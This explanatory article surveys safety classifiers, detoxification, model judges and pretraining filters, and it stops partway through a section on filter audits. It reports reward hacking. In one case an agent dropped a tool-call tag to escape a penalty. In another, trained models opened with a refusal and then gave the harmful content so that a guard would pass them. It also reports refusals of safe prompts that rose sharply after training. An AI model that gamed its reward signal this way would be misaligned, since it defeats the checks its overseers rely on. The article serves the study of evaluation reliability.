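
OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by having it label content under given policies and rewarding labels that matched those of human experts. The training is meant to teach it to apply policies in general, rather than the content of any one policy.

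### What the developers' tests measured

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model receives several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model reaches the right verdict under every policy. The table shows this accuracy and the F1 on two public datasets, all in percent.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set (2022) | ToxicChat |
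|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss 120B, without the safety training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B, without the safety training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

A model can score below 50% on several policies at once and still apply each one fairly accurately. If it were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training added 11 to 14 points on several policies at once but only 3 to 4 on ToxicChat, so scores on an ordinary benchmark are a poor guide to how well a model applies a policy. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each item had, or whether any two of them called for opposite verdicts.

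DynaGuard is a guard for user-defined policies, and PolicyGuard-4B detects policy violations. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested both guards on DynaBench, which accompanies DynaGuard, and PolicyGuardBench, which accompanies PolicyGuard-4B. On DynaBench, DynaGuard had an F1 of 75.5 and PolicyGuard-4B had 72.0. On PolicyGuardBench, PolicyGuard-4B had an F1 of 87.6 and DynaGuard had 59.3, about the same as Llama Guard 3.

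DynaGuard's lead on its own benchmark, DynaBench, is also small. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, trained on a fixed list of categories, scored 70.4 on it. Sadhu and colleagues found a likely reason. A word-counting model that never saw the policies had an AUC of 0.982 on DynaBench. Four of the seven compliance benchmarks they audited had this weakness, so a high score on any of those four is not evidence that a guard used the policy.

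CourtGuard, the system that Suleymanov and colleagues also used to audit labels, needs no fine-tuning. It splits the policy documents into overlapping passages and retrieves those most similar to the reply being checked. Two models debate the reply for two rounds, and then a third scores it from 1 to 3 for conflict with the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe. Half of the score comes from the model's estimate of danger, which may not match the policy. A reply that plainly breaks a rule but poses little danger gets 3 + 1 = 4 and counts only as borderline.

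To test CourtGuard on a new policy, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety rules with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and had it classify 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B each classified 90 correctly, and the ordinary gpt-oss 20B classified 86 correctly. That gap of four edits is too small to establish a difference. Each edit was also judged under only one policy, so the test didn't check whether a classifier changes its verdict when the policy changes. In a second test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases, but had read its reasoning first.

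### One item, two policies, opposite verdicts

A guard that ignores the policy can still do well on a test where most items get the same label under any ordinary policy. A better test presents each item under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives an example from AI agents. If an agent tries a forbidden operation and the attempt fails, it has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict under both policies, so it gets only one right in each pair and scores zero, while random guessing would score about 25%.

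In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built this test for images. They combined seven categories of risk, such as nudity and regulated goods, with settings such as medical education and family products to make 28 policies. For example, one nudity policy allows exposed bodies in medical images, and another forbids them everywhere. Three models recorded facts about each image, and a program derived the correct verdict from those facts and each policy's rules. The benchmark pairs 265 images with policies to make 2,000 combinations. The team also trained a guard, PolicyShiftGuard, and kept 12 of the policies out of its training.

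| Model | F1, policies seen | Pairs correct, policies seen | F1, policies unseen | Pairs correct, policies unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 63.6 | 4.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 |
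| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |

"Seen" and "unseen" refer to what PolicyShiftGuard was trained on. GuardReasoner-VL has a respectable F1 but gets almost no pairs right, so it must usually give an image the same verdict regardless of the policy.

On unseen policies, the larger PolicyShiftGuard's F1 falls by 20 points and its accuracy by 16, while its pair score falls by only about three. Its pair score there is 70.4, slightly above its overall accuracy of 69.9, although the pair score can never exceed accuracy within a group of matched items. This is possible because the pair score gives each group equal weight and leaves out items without a counterpart. Gemini has a higher F1 on these policies but gets fewer pairs right. The unseen policies come from the same team and the same seven categories as the seen ones, so a deployer's own policy document might be harder.

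Much of the gain came from training on matched pairs. For each pair, the team compared the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy with its score under the permissive one, and penalised the model if the first did not exceed the second by a set margin *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − (score under blocking policy − score under permissive policy))

With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. Removing this term lowered the 7B model's average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2.

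### The equivalent test on text

Sadhu and colleagues built a text benchmark that pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. An invented example shows how this works.

| Scenario | Rule A: delete records within 90 days | Rule B: keep records for at least a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company deletes records after 400 days | Violation | Allowed |
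| Company deletes records after 30 days | Allowed | Violation |

They also deleted, shuffled or replaced the rules in existing benchmarks, and the accuracy of every guard and activation probe they tested stayed the same. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have responded to the changes, because they never received the rules. LPG, a guard that did receive them, correctly named the position of the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. Naming the right clause therefore doesn't show that the verdict depends on it. The researchers' own detector also failed, which makes it harder to dismiss the audit as self-promotion.

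*LPG* (2026) had reported the same weakness in DynaGuard. Its test used texts that broke a policy and removed only the broken rules from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard correctly changed its verdict for 36% of the texts. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so for 64%, and for 82% when it reasoned first. This test favours models that seldom flag anything, since the correct new verdict is always "safe". But DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had almost the same F1 under the full policy (57 and 55), so the gap between 36% and 82% probably reflects a difference in how they use the rules.

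### When the model's own idea of harm prevails

These results support the objection that a model may apply its own standard of harm instead of the policy it is given. Piao and colleagues found further evidence when they labelled the same images under five policies. Under the most permissive policy, they labelled every image safe. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model fine-tuned under one fixed policy, classified only 16% of the images correctly under the permissive policy, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 47% correctly. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the permissive policy's text still mentions limits on incitement and targeted harassment.

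One remedy is the paired training that Song and colleagues used. Another is to let the model reason, the only approach that Sadhu and colleagues found avoided the failure. Song and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. After the first stage of training, their 7B model got 83% of pairs right on seen policies and 58% on unseen ones when it gave only a verdict, but 60% and 41% when it reasoned first. But the general-purpose models they didn't train did better with reasoning, so reasoning may mainly help models that haven't been directly trained to change their verdicts when the policy changes. OpenAI also cautions that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can misstate the policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows the policy.

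*PolicyGuard* (2026), a different system from PolicyGuard-4B, uses a program instead of the language model to make the final judgment. The system turns each rule of an organisation's policy into a logical formula. The language model answers simple factual questions about a document, and the program uses the answers to check whether the formula is satisfied. Changing the formula therefore always changes how the program treats the same facts, though the model can still get the facts wrong.

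### Verdicts that change with the wording

A classifier that responds to changes in a policy's meaning may also respond to changes that don't affect it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with four small general-purpose models that judged the recorded actions of AI agents. The researchers rephrased the policy or moved its exceptions, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the variation in the models' verdicts on identical inputs.

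Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. So the judges did use the policy, and Weng and colleagues overstate their case in saying that the judges react about equally strongly to both kinds of change. Half of the items in their main sample were deliberately ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the source benchmark, so the instability is probably lower on typical items. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes. A deployer can run the same check by testing several equivalent wordings on labelled examples before choosing one.

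### The cost of reasoning on every message

In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B took 0.09 seconds per image without reasoning and 20 seconds with it. CourtGuard makes at least five model calls for each reply, two for each side of the debate and one for the judge. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

OpenAI reduces computation in areas such as biology and self-harm by running a small, fast classifier first and sending only the texts it selects to Safety Reasoner. But a text that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. If the first selects 95% of harmful texts and the second catches 90% of those, the pair catches about 86%. A policy that covers a new subject may also require training a new first classifier, although the design was meant to avoid retraining. PolicyShiftGuard shows that a guard can work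 without the reasoning step and take only 0.16 seconds per image, but it needed special training data to do so.

Classifiers that read the policy aren't always the most accurate, even when cost is no concern. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer with a stable policy and plenty of labels may be better off training a conventional classifier.

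### Who decides what counts as harmful

When a classifier reads the policy as part of its input, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition and can change it in minutes, whereas the developer of a fixed guard chooses it for everyone. If deployers compare alternative definitions on live traffic, as OpenAI suggests, two users could send the same message on the same day and get different verdicts. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that vague or overly broad policies could lead to automated censorship.

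A written policy is easier to inspect than a definition implicit in training labels. A deployer can save the policy and the model version with every verdict, compare versions, and publish them. But the design doesn't require this, and an unrecorded edit to a prompt is as hard to trace as an unannounced update to an older classifier. Some deployers will not write their own definitions. OpenAI offers ready-made policies on risks to teenagers, and a deployer who copies them leaves the definitions to OpenAI.

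### Which causes of failure remain

This design directly addresses only one of the four causes of failure on new data, definition mismatch, and only to the extent that the verdict changes with the policy. The paired tests suggest that many current guards often fail to change their verdicts when the policy changes.

Unfamiliar text is still a problem for these classifiers. A policy can define a new slang term or name a new target only after someone has noticed it, and the model still has to interpret text unlike its training data. These classifiers can also still rely on shortcuts, such as treating a topic as a violation under every policy. A better policy won't correct a shortcut, though training on matched pairs can weaken it.

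This design does not address the base rate and may make it less stable. In Piao and colleagues' benchmark, the same set of images went from 0% unsafe under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Rewriting the policy therefore changes how common violations are, so the deployer has to measure precision again.

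## Detoxification that overfits to the scoring classifier

Detoxification is any method that lowers the rate at which a language model produces toxic text. The classifiers in the previous sections judged text they had not influenced, but most detoxification methods use a toxicity classifier to decide what the model should avoid. Researchers also use a classifier to measure the result, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs. When researchers use the same classifier for both, or two classifiers that make the same mistakes, the score can improve without readers finding the text any less toxic.

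### The worst of 25 continuations

The usual test of detoxification is *RealToxicityPrompts*. It took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The language model under test writes 25 continuations of each first half, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective scores them all.

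- **Expected maximum toxicity**: the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- **Probability of toxicity**: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Researchers report both measures separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48. The probability of toxicity can be this high even when few continuations are toxic. If every continuation had the same chance of being flagged, a 2.6% chance would be enough, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

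Taking the worst of 25 outputs also multiplies false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, a model that never writes anything toxic would still score about 0.22 on probability of toxicity (1 − 0.99²⁵). Perspective also seems less reliable on text from models than on text from people. Three of the benchmark's makers agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

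### Three methods and their scores

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings as detoxification became stronger. The experiment used an older kind of model, with 1.4 billion parameters, that only continued text and had no training to refuse. The team tried three detoxification methods, alone and in combination.

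To filter the training data, they used Perspective to score every document in C4, a large collection of web pages. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

The rejection method used a separate classifier to score each continuation. The classifier was a BERT model trained on Civil Comments, a public set of labelled comments. If a continuation scored below 0.01, the program kept it. Otherwise the model generated another, up to four in all. If none scored below 0.01, the program returned the one with the lowest score.

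The steering method, PPLM, uses a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the text is toxic. As the model generates text, PPLM shifts the activations in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity, while keeping the next-token probabilities close to what they would have been without the shift.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
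|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output rejection | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Steering | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training filter and output rejection | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Together, the strictest training filter and output rejection cut the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. The lowest probability in *RealToxicityPrompts* had been 0.17. Adding steering slightly lowered the expected maximum toxicity but did not change the probability.

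### What people thought of the outputs

For each method, Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations on whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. They oversampled high-scoring continuations and corrected for this when averaging. The annotators agreed about as well as the raters of Wikipedia comments had, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

Human annotators rated the model's output less toxic on average as the detoxification methods became stronger, roughly in step with Perspective's average score. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The evidence for this is weakest for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods, because only three samples still scored above 0.75.

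Many of the false alarms mentioned an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, the share was 30.2%. The share of high-scoring outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model didn't necessarily write about gay people or Muslims more often, since these shares also rise when other flagged outputs disappear. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged that 34% were toxic and so correctly flagged, 32% were false positives and 34% were unclear.

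Perspective's scores also differed between dialects, while the annotators' ratings showed no clear difference. Under Perspective, the most heavily filtered model had a probability of toxicity of 0.22 when prompted with tweets in African-American English, against 0.14 for tweets in English associated with white users. The annotators' average ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the ratings.

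### Rarity or overfitting

A fall in precision after detoxification can come from rarity alone, because precision drops with the base rate. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 90% when 10% of outputs are toxic, but only 29% when detoxification has reduced the toxic share to 0.5%. (Perspective's real false positive rate must have been far below 1% here, unless its false alarms clustered on a few prompts, because a 1% rate would have kept the probability of toxicity near 0.22.)

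A detoxification method can also overfit to the classifier by favouring toxic text that the classifier wrongly passes, which lowers the classifier's recall. Checking for this overfitting means examining the low-scoring outputs, where the missed toxicity would accumulate. False alarms among the high-scoring outputs are little evidence of it.

The study shows that Perspective's precision fell, as expected when toxic outputs become rarer, but it can't show that overfitting contributed. Average human toxicity ratings, which also covered low-scoring outputs, went down. So if the methods did shift some toxicity into forms that Perspective misses, the shift wasn't enough to cancel the improvement.

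The choice of classifiers makes it harder to tell whether detoxification overfit to Perspective. Welbl and colleagues used BERT to reject outputs so that they would not be filtering and scoring with the same classifier. An output that exploited one of BERT's mistakes still needed a low toxicity score from Perspective. The two classifiers may share mistakes, though, because BERT was fine-tuned on Civil Comments, a dataset published by researchers at Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. The team filtered the training data with Perspective itself because it most closely matched the automatic test, so direct overfitting was possible there.

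Rank correlations between the classifiers' scores and the human ratings provide a rough check for overfitting. If a detoxification method exploits one classifier's mistakes, that classifier's correlation with the human ratings should fall more than the other's.

| Method | Perspective and people | BERT and people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.05 (by Perspective) | 0.30 | 0.54 |
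| Output rejection (by BERT) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The training filter results fit the prediction, since Perspective lost more agreement than BERT. Output rejection shows the opposite pattern, and when all three methods are combined, both correlations are about the same as before detoxification. There are 300 outputs per method, and few of them are toxic after detoxification, so I don't expect these figures to be stable.

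 A cleaner test would match the base rates of the unfiltered and detoxified samples before comparing the classifier's precision on them.

### One tool for labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's role in research hid its errors. They found 241 papers that use or study it, including 18 critiques. Of the rest, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 29 used it to filter pretraining data. Researchers also trained other tools on Perspective's labels, then used Perspective to evaluate them.

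Suppose a filter based on Perspective wrongly removes harmless articles about gay people, and the model trained on the rest writes less about them. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's outputs, so the result of its mistake looks like an improvement. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made their model worse at predicting text about and by marginalised groups, a harm that the toxicity score doesn't measure.

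The reasoning is sound, but the review doesn't establish how often this happened or how much it mattered. The four counts add up to 223, so each paper is counted under only one use, and we can't tell from them how many studies used Perspective both to filter and to grade. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) continues the practice by lowering Perspective's score directly. The method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, generates a completion from each version, and scores the completions with Perspective. It uses the scores to estimate which change would lower toxicity most, makes that change, and repeats the process until the completion scores below 0.5.

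Perspective also graded the results, with 0.5 as the threshold. The share of 1,199 difficult prompts on which at least one of GPT-2 Large's three completions was flagged fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. A rival method, RAD, reduced the share to 4.6% at its strongest setting, yet its average maximum score was lower, at 0.134 against 0.156. A method that pushes scores only just below the grading threshold would produce this pattern, so the 0.3% is weak evidence of how toxic readers would find the text.

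Saglam and Kalogerias concede that their method, unlike the methods they compared it with, had access to the classifier that scored the outputs. So they repeated the scoring with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and their method again did better at comparable fluency. But Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three competitions, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors. They also justify the 0.5 threshold by citing 88% agreement between Perspective and people, but that figure is for web documents, and agreement on GPT-2's own text was 80%.

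*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two measures with less risk of overfitting. It grades mainly with Detoxify, but its method learns what to avoid from a collection of hate speech rather than from a classifier's score.

### When the grader changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. In February 2023, Perspective labelled 11,676 of the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts toxic, down from 21,744 in 2020. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

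Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of outputs classified as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place with the same outputs. Most of the score changes were small.

The update affected detoxification research more. Rescoring the same outputs lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared new scores for one method with old scores for another could have credited the newer method with about ten points that came from the update. UDDIA also lost ground to its rivals after the rescoring. A method that had exploited the old version's mistakes would also lose ground, but without human ratings we can't tell which ranking is closer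 to readers' judgments.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat this check on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts, which preserves a record of one version. Model judges, the newer language models that grade other models' outputs, pose a similar problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that upgrading the judge doesn't improve reliability uniformly.

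### Model judges as graders

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 language models as judges and found them a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. But where people have rechecked safety verdicts, most of the errors have been false positives. *SARSteer* (2025) rechecked 500 outputs and found that the judge had called 43 harmless ones unsafe and passed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 were refusals that also explained the danger or suggested a safe alternative. The topic apparently triggered these verdicts, much as the word "gay" triggered Perspective.

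A judge's low precision can come from a high false positive rate as well as from the rarity of unsafe responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a judge's verdicts on an AI agent's responses with and without stored memories. Without memories, 10% of the responses were unsafe and the judge's precision was 69%. With memories, 21% were unsafe, which should have raised precision, but it fell to 61% because the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of harmless responses, up from 4.5%. Welbl and colleagues' published results don't include the error counts needed for the same comparison.

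Selection can also exploit a judge's false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which draws on 6,442 human-verified samples, found that judges greatly overstate how often attacks on language models succeed. The problem is worst for attacks that make many attempts and keep the one that the judge rates harmful. With a 1% false positive rate and 100 independent attempts, such an attack would appear to succeed 63% of the time against a model that never gave a harmful reply. This is the opposite error from overfitted detoxification, which favours toxic text that the classifier passes.

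### Classifiers as training rewards

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a classifier than grading is, because it trains the language model to score highly. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the classifier scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls behaviour reward hacking when it maximises the score but degrades or bypasses the intended goal.

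Crude rewards fail in obvious ways. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward penalised any response to a malicious request that contained the tag for calling a software tool. The agent still tried to call tools, but without the tag, so the researchers added a classifier that checks for a refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that a keyword-based reward rose almost to its maximum within six training steps, while a model judge scored more strictly. Six steps are too few to show that longer training wouldn't have inflated the judge's scores too.

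A more accurate judge seems to be harder to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), language models trained against judges of answer correctness fooled the more accurate judges less (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14, over 12 pairings). However, judging correctness is a different task from judging safety.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with safety classifiers in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, refusing lowered the reward. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also labelled the replies, but their labels did not affect the reward.

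The team tracked missed harm, meaning replies that one of these outside judges called harmful but Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. They measured both how much missed harm there was and what share of all harm it made up. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful before training and Jev misses 15 of them. If training leaves 20 harmful replies, 8 of them missed, the share that Jev misses has risen from 15% to 40%, but readers see less of both missed and detected harm. If training instead leaves 30 missed replies, twice as many as before, the model has replaced some of the harm that Jev detects with harm that Jev misses.

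| Reward on harmful prompts | Successful attacks on Llama, two runs | Missed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Missed harm, by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | – | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | Fell in all 11 runs on both models | Fell in most runs |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points | Rose in both runs |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | Flat | Rose in both runs, clearly in one |

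With Jev's probability as the reward, the harm that Jev missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts in the main Llama run. Missed harm still became a larger share of all harm in most runs, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. There was no sign of the stronger kind of overfitting, though four of the 11 decreases in missed harm were too small to be statistically clear. Training with this reward also raised the Qwen model's refusals on one set of safe prompts from 18% to 48% in one run and to 77% in the other.

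Turning the same probability into a 0 or 1 reversed the trend. A reply with a 49% chance of being harmful then gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so the model gets no extra reward for becoming safer once it is below the threshold. Successful attacks still fell by more than 40%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the problem.

WildGuard's case resembles a known weakness of guard models, which can treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. Most of the replies behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, so a developer who used it as the sole grader would have missed the problem.

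Human ratings weaken all of these findings. Two people labelled 200 replies from the end of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label. As in 2021, people judged most of what the grader still flagged after training to be harmless. Nobody labelled replies from the start of training, so the audit can't show whether the grader's precision had fallen. The audit also didn't cover the runs with the 0-or-1 reward or with WildGuard, where the apparent overfitting could partly be an increase in false alarms.

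A developer can reduce the risk by grading with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that, after safety training, the team graded with WildGuard and a large Qwen model instead of Qwen3Guard. But different classifiers often make the same mistakes. On replies that people had labelled before any training, Jev confidently missed 30 harmful ones, and WildGuard missed 16 of the same 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of them, when independent errors would have produced about 3. In the later audit, people marked as harmful 10 of the replies that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. None of the 10 had a harmful label from both annotators, so people may also disagree about some of these replies.

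## Toxicity and hazard filters on pretraining data

A pretraining filter removes text before a language model can learn from it, whereas steering, output rejection and reward training all work on a model that has already learned from toxic text. Developers first built such filters to keep out toxic language, and some now also use them to keep out dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. A missed document does little damage when the filter targets toxicity, but a filter on dangerous knowledge can fail if it misses enough documents.

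### Words, documents and tokens

The crudest filter is a word list. C4, the collection of web pages that Welbl and colleagues used, excludes any page containing a term from a list of insults, slurs and sexual words, whatever the page is about.

A document filter runs a classifier over each document and deletes those that score above a threshold. It can take context into account, but it needs more computing power and has to keep or delete the whole document. If a 2,000-word travel blog includes 50 words of abuse, the filter either deletes 1,950 harmless words or lets the abuse through.

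*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a filter that scores each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In ordinary training, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. With a token filter, the software skips this adjustment for flagged tokens. A stricter version also replaces flagged tokens with a placeholder, so they never appear in the model's input.

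The mistakes of a pretraining filter are harder to notice than those of an output filter. A user who gets a stock apology knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the request or complain, and the deployer can change the threshold the same day. But users can't tell which pages are missing from a model's training data, and the writers of those pages never hear that they were removed. Outsiders can't check either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers mention filtering out harmful content, but none gives precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is similarly brief, mentioning filters for sexual content and personal data and leaving tailored detection of individual harms for later.

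A single mistake matters less in a pretraining filter, though, because a model learns from hundreds of millions of documents. The damage comes from mistakes that repeat, such as deleting text by or about the same group of people.

### What a toxicity filter costs

Welbl and colleagues measured how much worse a language model became when they filtered its C4 training data with Perspective. They mainly used loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The table gives the loss on C4 text that Perspective scored below 0.1, C4 text that it scored at 0.5 or more, and Wikipedia articles.

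| Model | Documents kept | Least toxic text | Most toxic text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| No filter, smaller model | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

With the strictest filter, the model's overall loss was about equal to that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. All versions trained for the same number of steps, and the team saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets, so the decline probably came from the kinds of text removed rather than the amount.

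The mildest filter offered a much better trade-off. It removed 15% of the documents and barely changed the loss on the least toxic text. It also lowered the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.28, more than half the strictest filter's improvement.

Filtering increased the model's loss unevenly across groups. Without a filter, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss on tweets in African-American English was already higher than on tweets in English associated with white users (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering raised it by more.

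Perspective more often classifies tweets in African-American English as toxic, so a filter based on it would probably remove more text in that dialect. The dialect was already rare in C4, where Dodge and colleagues (2021) found it in only 0.07% of documents. Xu and colleagues (2021) had already reported that detoxification does more damage to a model's command of African-American English. Their agreement with Welbl and colleagues makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one model.

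Loss can fail to reveal this kind of harm, as Welbl and colleagues show for output filters. If an output filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by no more than

−ln(ε) ÷ *n*

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about women and accepts everything else. For a text of 100 tokens, ε is 0.01 and the loss rises by at most 0.046, even though texts about women become about a hundred times rarer relative to other texts. A small rise in loss is therefore poor evidence that a filter treats groups fairly. Welbl and colleagues apply the same caution to pretraining filters, so the gaps they measured may understate the harm.

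### An audit of filters and guards

Word lists have a similar problem. According to Dodge and colleagues, lists like C4's remove non-pornographic text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared C4's list with newer filters and with guard models.

They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. They ran four filters on those sentences: C4's list of sexual words, a list of slurs, a classifier used to build the Dolma training corpus, and HateBERT. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. They also ran three guard models on the flagged sentences and on 257,210 unflagged ones from the same documents.

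The table shows how often four of the seven systems flagged sentences that mention each group, counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as a flag.

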